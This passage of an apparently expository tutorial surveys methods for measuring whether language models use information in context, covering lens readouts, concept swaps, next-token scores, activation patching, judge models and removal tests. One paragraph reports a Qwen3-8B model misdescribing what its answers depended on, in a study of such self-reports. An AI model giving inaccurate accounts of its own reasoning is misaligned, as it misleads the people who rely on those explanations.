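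Neither assumption in the calculation holds for real readouts. Hidden states change gradually from layer to layer, so a word in the top ten at one layer is likely to be there at the next. Matches therefore cluster, and a token with a given average match rate is less likely to match at least once than the formula implies. Tokens are also far from equally likely to match. Common words rank high in many contexts, and so do words associated with the prompt.

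In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) give an example of association. They showed a Claude model a list of words and read its hidden states with a refined form of the logit lens. After the single word "shark", the readout contained "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". If a question about sharks had "ocean" as its bridge entity, a researcher would probably find that word in the readout whether or not the model needed it for the answer.

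For this reason, researchers working with real data need matched control words. A suitable control belongs to the same category as the target, is about as common, has a similar number of tokens, and is about as closely associated with the rest of the prompt. For a question about someone born in Argentina, "Chile" is a far better control than "spoon". The researcher runs the same search for the target and its controls. If the target passes in 60% of questions and its controls in 45%, most of that 60% can be explained without assuming that the model retrieved the bridge entity.

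Another solution is to keep the word and change the prompt, as Yang and colleagues did, so that the word's frequency affects both sides of the comparison equally. Gurnee and colleagues used a similar control when they told models to think about a concept, such as citrus fruits, while copying an unrelated sentence. They counted a success if the concept ranked first at any layer and token. Without the instruction, the same search almost never succeeded, so chance can't explain the successes. But telling the model to ignore the concept also produced some successes, and merely mentioning the concept could have almost as much effect as telling the model to concentrate on it. A control prompt therefore has to mention the same words as the original whenever possible.

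### What a bridge entity reveals about the computation

Even a genuine match doesn't show how the model reached its answer. Biran and colleagues inferred from their results that the model identifies the bridge entity in early layers, and that the final answer appears at the end of the prompt only in later ones. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this order holds for longer chains. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J-6B and Llama 3-8B on questions with up to four hops, using only those where the model answered the whole question and every separate hop correctly.

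With two hops, the bridge entity became readable before the answer, as expected. In Llama 3-8B, the bridge entity first became readable at the subject of the question at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer at the last token at layer 10.1. With four hops, the order reversed. The answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity became readable at the subject at layer 5.6. A model that had to work through the chain one hop at a time could not produce the four-hop order.

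Liu and colleagues propose that models recall many related facts at once in early layers, guided by the words read so far, and select among them later. To test whether the early readouts matter, they ran each model with random noise added to the subject, copied individual activations from that run into a normal one, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer activations lowered that probability more at the last few tokens than at the subject, while in Llama 3 the effect at the last few tokens was much smaller. Early recall of the answer therefore seems to influence GPT-J, the weaker model, more. The researchers describe their account as a hypothesis, and their evidence comes from two fairly small models.

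They also filtered the Patchscopes continuations by sentence similarity, because output from early layers can be noisy and may mention a relevant entity by coincidence. Such a false match would make the entity seem to appear in an earlier layer than it did. They reported results with and without the filters, and the reversal for four-hop questions in Llama 3 appeared in every version.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small eight-layer model from scratch on artificial facts, each linking two invented entities by a relation. The model learned all the single facts, but its training data combined only some of them into two-hop questions. This approach let the researchers control exactly what the model was trained on, which is impossible with a model trained on web text.

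The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if it had seen the second-hop fact used in that role during training. If it had seen that fact only on its own, it consistently failed, however long training continued. The logit lens showed the bridge entity strongly by layer 5, at the token for the first hop's relation. The researchers replaced that hidden state with one for the same entity taken from a different fact. Late in training, the model still answered correctly after this replacement, but its accuracy dropped when they replaced the state with noise. So on questions the model could answer, it used the bridge entity found by the lens.

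Each question lists an entity, the relation for the first hop and then the relation for the second. Since the model reads from left to right, its hidden state at the first relation cannot depend on the second. Two questions that begin with the same entity and first relation therefore have identical readouts there. No threshold can separate them, even if the model answers one correctly and always fails the other.

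Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to what the upper layers learned. When the model answers a single-fact question, its lower layers have already retrieved the answer, and the upper layers only need to convert it into an output. The upper layers learn to combine a bridge entity with a further relation only if two-hop examples require it. Using the same weights for the lower and upper halves of the model largely corrected the problem. This artificial eight-layer model may differ from large ones in many ways, but it shows that a model can encode the right bridge entity and store both facts, yet still be unable to use them together.

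### Exchanging one concept for another

A lens readout becomes stronger evidence of use if changing the concept it displays also changes the answer in a predictable way. Gurnee and colleagues designed such a test for Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects the assumption that a direction has the same meaning at every layer. They measured how small changes to a hidden state at layer l affect the final hidden states at the same token and all later ones, then averaged the effects over a thousand prompts. The result is a matrix Jₗ for each layer:

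J-lens(hₗ) = softmax(W · norm(Jₗ hₗ))

If Jₗ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, the J-lens is the ordinary logit lens. Because the average includes later tokens, a high-ranking word is one the model is inclined to produce at some point, not necessarily next. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers, and the J-lens gives readable results in earlier layers than the logit lens does. In roughly the first third of the model, both lenses give mostly noise. The J-lens assigns one direction to each vocabulary token, so in its basic form it has no entry for a name of several tokens.

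The researchers usually sorted the scores and inspected the top words, but the cutoff varied with the experiment. They required first place for concepts that the model had to keep in mind, but accepted the top three for the language of a passage and the top ten for grammatical terms such as "adjective". They also read different tokens in different experiments, including the colon just before an answer and every token of a passage. These choices suit exploration, but they make the frequencies hard to compare across experiments.

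Their causal test exchanges two concepts inside the hidden state. Let V be a matrix whose two columns are the J-lens directions for "spider" and "ant", and let V⁺ be its pseudoinverse, which recovers how much of each direction the state contains:

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here c holds the two amounts and σ swaps them. The part of the hidden state perpendicular to both directions stays the same. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model normally answers 8, and "spider" appears in its middle layers. After the swap, it answered 6, the number of legs on an ant.

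The researchers repeated this on 50 two-hop prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fit the replacement became the model's top choice in 54% of trials for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Only that answer counted as a success, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. The "spider" direction might, however, already contain some of the answer "8". To check, the researchers swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each kind of swap took effect. Swapping the animals worked earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, as one would expect if the model identifies the animal before it retrieves the number of legs.

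A broader test checked whether the same exchange, such as France for China, could change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent in different prompts. The exchange succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present before the exchange, particularly number words. The model may represent small numbers in a different form, or the J-lens directions may not match the form it uses.

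Gurnee and colleagues also found that the same readout appeared whether or not the task depended on it. When they gave the model passages in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often whatever the task. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language. When it had to name a famous author in that language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the model had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must have used information about the language other than what the lens displayed.

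In the opposite case, the model used information that did not appear in the J-lens. When it continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right column, which requires some record of how many characters it has written, yet no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, number words appeared at twenty tokens of the same passage and the model answered 46. Replacing the representations of the forties with those of the sixties changed the answer to 65 but had no effect on where the model broke its lines. Anthropic's summary of the work also lists the recall of simple facts among the tasks that do not involve the representations shown by the lens, so a model may use a fact without its name ever ranking high there.

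## Scores for the next token

Researchers usually run the model once with the information in the prompt and once without it, then compare the final-layer token scores at one output position, normally the last token before the answer. They don't need to train a classifier or assume that a direction keeps its meaning from layer to layer.

Such comparisons take little compute, because each prompt needs only one pass through the model. They are also exact, because that pass gives the probabilities themselves instead of an estimate from a sample. Researchers can therefore use them to detect small effects. Suppose a notice raises the probability that an answer begins with "Lyon" from 0.02 to 0.03. A researcher can read that change directly from the scores. A researcher who instead counted the first words of sampled answers would need nearly 4,000 answers in each condition to have an 80% chance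 of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level.

### Comparing two sets of scores

The simplest measure is the change in the target token's probability. Let x be the question, c the added information, which researchers usually call the context, and t the target token:

probability change = p(t | x, c) − p(t | x)

A change in a token's probability is easy to interpret, but its size depends heavily on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

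Logit difference compares the target with a rival token r:

logit difference = zₜ − zᵣ = ln(pₜ / pᵣ)

In the parcel example, "Lyon" had a probability of 0.03 and "Paris" 0.01 at the first token of the answer, so the logit difference was 1.1. If the probabilities without the notice were 0.001 and 0.02, the difference would be −3.0. The notice would then have raised the logit difference by 4.1, although it raised the probability of "Lyon" by less than 0.03. The subtraction also cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as a prompt that makes the model more likely to begin with the name of a city.

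When the expected answer has several tokens, a researcher can add up their log-probabilities. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, define the contextual log-likelihood gain of a context C for a question Q whose correct answer consists of the tokens y₁ to y_T:

LL(Q, C) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, Q, C) − Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, Q)

This calculation uses teacher forcing, in which the researcher feeds the model the correct preceding tokens regardless of what it would have written. The gain therefore spans several output positions and covers only one wording of the answer.

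Liu and colleagues tested whether log-likelihood separates good context from bad on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with supporting documents. They had a language model replace the right answer in each document with a wrong one. The right answer had a higher log-likelihood with the original document than with the altered one in 84.8% of cases, averaged over four models, and a higher log-likelihood than with an unrelated document in 76.6%. When asked to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, the models gave a higher number with the original document than with the altered one in only about 20% of cases. Ties counted as failures, which may explain why this figure is so far below 50%.

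Other researchers compare the whole distribution of possible answers. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σₐ P(a) ln[P(a) / Q(a)]

It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues built two scores on it in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024):

persuasion(c, q) = D(p(A | c, q) ‖ p(A | q))

susceptibility(q) = Σ_c p(c) · persuasion(c, q)

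A is the model's answer to question q, and p(A | q) is the distribution of answers averaged over the contexts under study. The persuasion score measures how far one context shifts the answers from that average. Susceptibility is the average persuasion score for a question, and equals the mutual information between context and answer. It is zero if the distribution of answers is the same in every context, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if half the contexts make the model certain of Lyon and the other half make it certain of Paris.

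A divergence reflects every change in the distribution, relevant or not. For example, a notice in French might lead the model to begin its reply in French, which would produce a large divergence even if the model ignored the new address.

### Accumulated context usage

Hagström and colleagues raise this objection to whole-distribution measures in their work on real claims and evidence. They also object that logit differences have no fixed scale, which makes comparisons difficult, and take no account of the direction in which the evidence should move the model. Their own score, accumulated context usage or ACU, applies to a model that must judge a claim as True, False or None, where None means that the evidence is insufficient. It divides the change in each answer's probability by the largest change possible in that direction:

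ΔP(t) = [P(t | C, E) − P(t | C)] / [1 − P(t | C)] if the probability rises or stays the same

ΔP(t) = [P(t | C, E) − P(t | C)] / P(t | C) if the probability falls

C is now the claim and E the evidence. The score is an average over the three answers:

ACU = (1/3) Σₜ D(t) ΔP(t)

D(t) is 1 for the answer the evidence favours and −1 for the other two. An ACU of 1 means all the probability has moved to the favoured answer. A negative value means the model has moved away from the evidence, which the researchers call context repulsion. D(t) comes from human judgements of what each passage supports, so a mislabelled passage can reverse the sign of the ACU. Agreement between annotators ranged from 0.50 to 0.80 across the sources of claims, where 1 is perfect agreement.

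Suppose the evidence supports a claim that the model already leans towards accepting. Its probabilities for True, False and None go from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1:

ΔP(True) = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.60

ΔP(False) = −0.2 / 0.3 = −0.67

ΔP(None) = −0.1 / 0.2 = −0.50

ACU = (0.60 + 0.67 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.59

Now suppose the model starts out fairly sure that the claim is false, and the supporting evidence moves its probabilities from 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1:

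ΔP(True) = 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.33

ΔP(False) = −0.3 / 0.8 = −0.38

ΔP(None) = 0

ACU = (0.33 + 0.38 + 0) / 3 = 0.24

The model still answers False. In fact, the evidence changes the top answer in neither case, because the model that leaned towards True would have answered True anyway. Under greedy decoding the evidence makes no difference to a one-word answer, while under sampling it makes True more likely in both cases. The other measures rank the two cases differently:

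| Measure | Model starts at True | Model starts at False |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the probability of True | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Change in the log-probability of True | 0.47 | 1.39 |
| Change in logit difference, True against False | 1.57 | 1.86 |
| KL divergence of the new distribution from the old | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| ACU | 0.59 | 0.24 |

Measured by ACU, the evidence influenced the model that already agreed with it more than twice as much as the model that disagreed. The order reverses when influence is measured by log-probability, logit difference or divergence. ACU expresses a change as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction, while the logarithmic measures depend on ratios between probabilities. A researcher who reports only one of them therefore partly determines in advance which cases will count as strong use.

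Rescaling can also magnify negligible changes. Suppose the model is almost certain both before and after seeing the evidence, and its probabilities go from 0.990, 0.008 and 0.002 to 0.993, 0.006 and 0.001. ACU is then 0.35, which is higher than when evidence raised the probability of True from 0.1 to 0.4. An average over many claims can include such scores.

Hagström and colleagues used ACU to compare their dataset, DRUID, with two artificial ones that researchers often use to study context. CounterFact consists of short template sentences, and ConflictQA contains many passages written by language models. On both artificial datasets, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B followed supporting evidence much more than refuting evidence, and refuting evidence often caused context repulsion (a negative ACU). On DRUID, context repulsion was rare and supporting evidence had a weaker effect. Studies that use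 only artificial data may therefore overstate how strongly models follow supporting documents and how often they resist refuting ones.

The researchers suggest that the way the artificial data was made explains much of this. Llama 2 7B wrote the ConflictQA claims, and passages that agree with what a model has already learned tend to influence it more. The CounterFact sentences are so odd that both tested models gave them very low probabilities. Evidence also contradicts the model more often in artificial data. Supporting evidence contradicted Llama's initial answer in 97% of CounterFact cases, compared with 58% in DRUID.

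On DRUID, no single feature of a passage predicted its influence well. References to outside sources and word overlap between claim and evidence correlated little with ACU. The origin of the passage mattered more, since both models followed refuting evidence more closely when it came from a fact-checking site. The researchers suggest that such articles address the claim directly and assertively, but stress that their correlations can't establish a cause.

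### A binary score and a continuous one

A simpler approach is to look only at the top-ranked token. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines a binary context utilisation score, BCU, that does this. If the context is relevant, BCU is 1 when the model predicts the token that the context promotes. If the context is irrelevant, BCU is 1 when the model makes the same prediction as it did without any context. Otherwise, it is 0. The paper's continuous score, CCU, measures how adding the context changes the tokens' probabilities.

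CUB is a benchmark for techniques that try to make models follow useful context or resist distracting context. It covers 11 models, from GPT-2 XL to GPT-4.1, and seven techniques, including fine-tuning, better prompts, dividing the task between several model instances, suppressing particular attention heads, and adjusting the output scores during decoding. The researchers tested the techniques on CounterFact, DRUID and Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset with passages from Wikipedia. Each dataset contains gold context (relevant and reliable), conflicting context (contradicting what the model has learned) and irrelevant context.

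Hagström and colleagues report the same trends with BCU and CCU, and base their main analysis on BCU. Most techniques did not handle all three kinds of context well, and many performed better on artificial than on realistic data. Larger models generally used context better on Natural Questions and DRUID, although fine-tuning made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model perform as well as an unmodified 32-billion-parameter one on Natural Questions.

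The scores can agree on average but differ on individual items. In the examples above, the evidence raised True by 0.3 for both claims, but BCU would be 1 for the claim the model already leaned towards accepting and 0 for the other. The score of 1 would not show that the model used the evidence, because the model would have answered True anyway. This problem affects gold context in particular. With conflicting context, a prediction that matches the context usually reflects a change, since the researchers chose contexts that contradict the model's earlier knowledge. For CounterFact, they selected facts that Pythia 6.9B had memorised and found that every other model had memorised at least 70% of them.

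The trends for irrelevant context are also less reliable on DRUID, where only about 17 of the 4,302 test items have such context. Both scores come from the same output, so their agreement isn't evidence that the researchers read that output at the right position.

### Activation patching

Researchers also use token scores to find where in a model a piece of information takes effect. One way is activation patching, the copying technique with which Ding and Zhang corrected some wrong answers. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". The researcher first runs the model on this clean prompt and stores its activations, which are the intermediate results of its computation. The researcher then runs the model on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". Finally, the researcher runs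 the corrupted prompt again, but replaces the activation of one component with the stored value from the clean run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component probably matters for the answer.

The effect of a patch is usually partial, so its size depends on the score. Zhang and Nanda compare three definitions:

probability effect = P_patched(Paris) − P_corrupted(Paris)

logit-difference effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

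KL effect = D(P_clean ‖ P_corrupted) − D(P_clean ‖ P_patched)

LD is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs gives a scale on which 0 means the patch restored nothing and 1 means it fully restored the original preference.

A 2022 study by Meng and colleagues concluded that models retrieve facts mainly while processing the last token of the subject, such as the final piece of "Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda re-examined this claim in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. They restored the outputs of the model's feed-forward blocks, five neighbouring layers at a time, and added up the effects over all layers. The table gives the total effect at the last subject token divided by the total effect at the middle subject tokens.

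| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Similar subject in place of the original | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise added to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the subject is replaced with a similar one, the last token appears more than four times as important as the middle tokens by probability, but only slightly more important by logit difference. When random noise is used instead, the two scores disagree about which tokens had the larger effect. One gives a ratio of 0.77 between the last token's effect and that of the middle tokens, so by that score the middle tokens had the larger effect.

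Noise may also disrupt the model in ways that no real prompt would. In another task, Zhang and Nanda studied attention heads that normally place 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. When the researchers added noise, the heads placed 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on another. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing the key words with similar ones, instead of adding noise, whenever possible.

Measuring probability can also miss components that make the right answer less likely. Zhang and Nanda show this in GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Two attention heads make the correct name less likely. When the researchers corrupted the sentence by swapping one name for the other, the average probability of the original answer was only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. They counted a head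 as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which put the lower cutoff at −0.027. They therefore missed one of the two heads, which had an effect of −0.022. They found both when they used logit difference, which has no such floor.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise against rank, accuracy and other discrete scores when researchers are still exploring which components matter. Suppose ten components each add 1 to the target's logit. If the target needs 9.5 to rank first, removing any one component drops it to second place, so every component looks indispensable. If it needs only 8.5, removing any one component doesn't change the rank, so all ten look irrelevant, even though they contribute the same amount as before. Discrete scores are more suitable for a final check of a complete hypothesis, when researchers want to know whether the model still answers correctly.

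Continuous scores have weaknesses too. Log-probability hardly rises once the target is close to certain. Logit difference can rise because a patch has damaged the model and made it less confident in its wrong answer. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several scores, which takes little compute compared with running the model. When the scores disagree, they trust logit difference most.

Whichever score is used, patching can only trace information that differs between the two prompts. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre tests where the model handles the landmark, but testing where it handles the language requires replacing the English sentence with one in another language, such as Italian. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary.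 If the answer depends on two components together, damaging either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either component is enough by itself, damaging only one leaves the answer unchanged.

### Answers outside the compared pair

Logit difference and similar margins compare two answers that the researcher has chosen, and exclude everything else the model might write. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) used such a margin to study models that accept both text and images. Each prompt contained a false statement about a person, building or artwork, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, followed by a question about the same subject, which was either named or shown in a picture.

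Most models ignored the false statement more often when the question contained a picture, and gave the answer they had learned in training. When the question was which country a building is in, Gemma-3-12B gave the learned answer in 83% of cases with a picture and in 2% with a name. To find out why, the researchers disabled parts of the models and measured the change in this margin:

M = log P(yₚ) − log P(y_c)

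Here yₚ is the answer learned in training and y_c is the answer in the prompt. Each probability covers the full sequence of tokens in the answer. Suppose the learned answer, "France", has a probability of 0.6 and the prompt's answer, "Japan", has a probability of 0.3, so M is 0.69. If disabling some layers reduces these probabilities to 0.06 and 0.03, M stays the same, although the model now gives another reply 91% of the time. If they fall to 0.02 and 0.03, M drops to −0.41. A researcher who looked only at M would conclude that the model had switched to the answer in the prompt, but the model would give that answer only 3% of the time.

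Paraselli and colleagues recognised this risk and had another language model sort the generated answers into learned, contextual and neither. When they blocked attention from the subject to the false statement, fewer than 10% of the answers were classed as neither. When they disabled feed-forward blocks, the share stayed fairly low, although it rose in Ministral-3-8B. Excluding those answers did not change the overall trend. The margin was therefore a reasonable guide in these experiments, but the researchers had to check the generated answers to establish that.

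### Making the answer come next

A next-token score is most informative when the answer is a natural next token, and researchers often write their prompts to ensure this. In *Forbidden Facts*, a study of conflicting instructions, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told Llama-2 to respond with a single word and no punctuation, and to avoid one forbidden word. They gave it the start of a factual statement, such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". They measured the log-odds of the correct answer, ln[p / (1 − p)], at the last token of the prompt. Forbidding the correct answer reduced its odds more than a thousandfold on average, compared with forbidding an incorrect one.

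When the reply is one word, the next-token score covers almost the whole answer, so effects are easy to measure. In one prompt the forbidden word was "floor", and the model gave "California" a probability of 96.3%. When Wang and colleagues described the assistant as "from California", that probability fell to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the top answer. This result applies to a model under strict format instructions, and the same two words might have affected an ordinary reply differently.

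Researchers can also begin the reply for the model. Paraselli and colleagues asked for an answer of one to three words and placed the stub "Answer:" at the start of the model's turn. The stub serves the same purpose as "The parcel should go to" in the parcel example and has the same drawback. The researcher must still decide which forms of the word to include, because many vocabularies have separate tokens for a word with and without a preceding space. Wang and colleagues added together upper-case and lower-case variants for a similar reason. The score after the stub may also not match the answer the model then writes.

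Neither method works well for models that write out their reasoning first. The next token after the question then belongs to the reasoning, and the answer may come hundreds of tokens later. A model forced to answer immediately may give a different answer. Paraselli and colleagues required the models to identify the subject, write three or four sentences of reasoning, and then answer. In Ministral-3-8B, the share of learned answers fell from 32% to 2.5% when the question named the subject and from 62% to 33% when it showed a picture. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both shares rose slightly. The new prompt also included two worked examples, so the reasoning may not account for the whole change. Even so, scores from the original prompt would have predicted Ministral's answers under the new one poorly.

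Reading the score later, just before the final answer, creates a different difficulty. The probability of an answer a is an average over all the reasoning texts r that the model might write:

P(a | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) · P(a | x, r)

A score taken after one reasoning text gives a single value of P(a | x, r). Suppose the model has written "The notice says the office has moved to Lyon, so the parcel should go to". The next token is almost certain to be "Lyon", even if the researcher deletes the notice from the prompt. Comparing the scores with and without the notice while keeping this reasoning fixed therefore misses the notice's effect on the reasoning, where the model wrote "Lyon" because of the notice. To include that effect, the researcher has to let the model write new reasoning in each condition.

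## Criteria applied to the generated answer

Researchers who score complete answers rather than individual tokens need a rule for deciding whether the model used the information. The loosest rule accepts any answer that contains the target string. A stricter one requires the answer to match the string exactly. Some researchers instead ask a second language model to judge whether the answer relies on the information. Others remove or alter the information and check whether the answer changes, which is the only one of these criteria that tests for use in the behavioural sense.

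All four can fail in both directions. In the parcel example, suppose the researcher wants to know whether the model's choice of city depends on the notice:

| Criterion | An answer it wrongly accepts | An answer it wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|
| The answer contains "Lyon" | "We have offices in Lyon and Paris. Send it to Paris", from a model that lists both offices with or without the notice | "Send it to our new premises" |
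| The answer is exactly "Lyon" | "Lyon", from a model that already linked the office with that city | "Lyon, France" |
| A judge says the answer relies on the notice | "According to the notice, Lyon", from a model that would have chosen Lyon anyway | "Lyon", with no mention of the notice, from a model that would otherwise have chosen Paris |
| The answer changes without the notice | "Lyon", from a model that wavers between two cities and happened to pick the other one the second time | "Lyon", when a letterhead in the prompt gives the same city |

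### Matching strings

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put false sentences into the prompts of five models, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. An answer counted as following the sentence if it contained the false name. The search ignored words of fewer than six letters, so it could miss short surnames such as "Nolan", a limitation the paper acknowledges.

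Some answers contained neither the false name nor the one the model had learned. When the models gave their own answer before seeing the false sentence, DeepSeek V3 produced such answers 25.5% of the time, compared with 0.7–5.9% for the other models. The measured association between a fact's popularity and DeepSeek's resistance to the false sentence depended on how these answers were classified. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.17 when they counted as resisting the sentence and 0.28 when they counted as following it.

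A string search also can't distinguish an assertion from a denial. Zhou and colleagues give the example "Vivaldi wrote it, not Bach", which contains the suggested answer "Bach" but rejects it. Exact matching avoids this mistake but fails when a model answers in a sentence. It works best when the format restricts the possible answers, as with the letters of a multiple-choice question. On short trivia answers from two Qwen3 models, exact matching and a judge gave the same label in 94–99% of cases. On a larger set with longer answers, they agreed in 88–99%.

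### Asking a judge

A judge model can recognise that two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Zhou and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash for this and compared its decisions on 100 answers with those of two people. One person agreed with the model on 89% and the other on 99%, while the two people agreed with each other on 88%. The disagreements were mostly about long answers that hedged or listed several options.

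The judge's mistakes could still change the conclusion about whether the model used a suggestion. The judge treated "rain" and "raindrops" as different answers to a question about a song lyric, so suggesting "raindrops" appeared to change the model's answer when it probably changed only the wording. It also treated "coypu" as a match for "Myocastor coypus", although the model never produced the Latin name without the suggestion.

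A more serious problem arises when the judge marks an answer wrong because the information being tested is false or harmful. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) describes a question about whether a toothache can be treated at home. The accompanying passage said yes and recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The tested model repeated the passage, as the task required, and the reference answer was "Yes", but GPT-4o, acting as the judge, marked the response incorrect because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.79 between the judge and human annotators and 0.90 between the annotators themselves. The sample is small, but the direction of the error matters because researchers often use false documents, whose contents a model can't have learned in training. Such a judge is most likely to miss that the model followed the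 text when the documents are false.

Judging whether an answer *relies* on a piece of information is harder, because the text may misdescribe what the answer depends on. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to end its answers with a line naming any information it had depended on, and then examined its remaining errors. Two of them would mislead a judge who read only the answers. Asked which character Patrick Duffy played in *Dallas*, the model answered "Bobby Ewing" in all four runs without a suggestion. When a user suggested J.R. Ewing, it gave that name and stated that it had relied on nothing. Asked how many houses a game of Monopoly contains, it gave the user's suggestion of 32 and added, "I would not have given this answer without it," although it had also answered 32 in all four runs without a suggestion.

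### The removal test

The removal test replaces the model's account of its answer with a comparison. Zhou and colleagues define influence for a piece of information s that supports a known answer aₛ. They draw one answer a with s in the prompt, then N counterfactual answers, which are answers to the same prompt without s. If c of these match aₛ, the label is:

influential, if a matches aₛ and c ≤ L

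non-influential, if a does not match aₛ, or c ≥ U

unscored, otherwise

The cutoffs given earlier correspond to N = 4, L = 1 and U = 3. For each counterfactual answer, the model reasons again from the question, so the comparison includes any effect the suggestion had on the reasoning.

Four answers give only a rough estimate of how often a model would produce aₛ unaided. Suppose it would do so 30% of the time, and always does so when someone suggests it. The number of matches among four independent answers follows a binomial distribution:

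P(influential) = P(c ≤ 1) = 0.7⁴ + 4 × 0.3 × 0.7³ = 0.65

P(unscored) = P(c = 2) = 6 × 0.3² × 0.7² = 0.26

P(non-influential) = P(c ≥ 3) = 4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 + 0.3⁴ = 0.08

The same suggestion, with the same effect on the same model, could therefore receive any of the three labels. Other unaided rates give these probabilities:

| Unaided rate of the suggested answer | Influential | Unscored | Non-influential |
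|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| 30% | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 70% | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.65 |

Sampling more answers would reduce the noise, but it would also change how the 30% case is classified. With twenty answers and cutoffs in the same proportion, 5 and 15, the suggestion would be classified as influential with probability 0.42 and left unscored with probability 0.58. Because the unaided rate of 30% is above the lower cutoff of 25%, the case would almost always be unscored with enough answers, even though the suggestion raises the rate to 100%.

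The test can also label a suggestion "influential" when it had no effect, because it uses only one answer with the suggestion present. If a model gives aₛ 30% of the time with or without the suggestion, that single answer matches the suggestion in 30% of cases, and the test labels 65% of those "influential". It would therefore wrongly label about 20% of all answers. This share is not noticeably higher for any other rate at which the model gives aₛ without the suggestion.

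Few of the questions Zhou and colleagues used were this uncertain, and only 1–6% of the user suggestions were unscored. On one set of questions, they drew eight answers with the suggestion and eight without. Where the test had found influence, adding the suggestion made the suggested answer more common by an average of 82 percentage points for the untrained model. The increase was 50 points or more in at least 91% of these cases. Their main comparisons also held under a stricter rule, with L = 0 and U = 4. These checks support the cutoffs for trivia questions with one short answer. Many more cases would fall near the cutoffs on questions where a model's answers often vary.

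Researchers can alter information instead of removing it. The model is unlikely to produce the altered answer by itself, so giving that answer is good evidence that it used the information. However, a model may reject a false version of a document whose true version it would have used. When Jeripity Venkata showed Llama 4 Maverick a false sentence without any prior answer, the model followed it for 94.7% of obscure facts and 72.0% of well-known ones. Some of the sentences it rejected were absurd, such as one saying that *Breaking Bad*, which first aired in 2008, was directed by a film-maker who had died decades earlier.

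The instruction matters even more. When told to answer only from the document, all five models followed the same false sentences essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed them 6% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%. But telling a model to ignore a passage does not remove the passage's influence. Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to rely only on what it had learned in training. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible.

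### Agreement and dependence

A model's agreement with a suggestion is least reliable as evidence that it used the suggestion when the suggestion is correct. Zhou and colleagues classified 462 questions by whether Qwen3-8B answered them correctly without help. With a correct suggestion in the prompt, the model answered 427 of them correctly. It could already answer 334 of these without the suggestion, which influenced only the other 93 answers. Inferring use from agreement would therefore have been wrong in 78% of the 427 cases.

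A match between the answer and the suggestion is stronger evidence of influence when the suggestion is wrong, because a model seldom arrives at the same wrong answer by itself. A rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two match had a balanced accuracy of 0.94–0.99 on wrong suggestions for the three main models in the study, but only 0.53–0.58 on correct suggestions for the two Qwen models. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the share of influential cases classified correctly and the share of non-influential cases classified correctly. Guessing gives 0.50, as does giving the same verdict every time.

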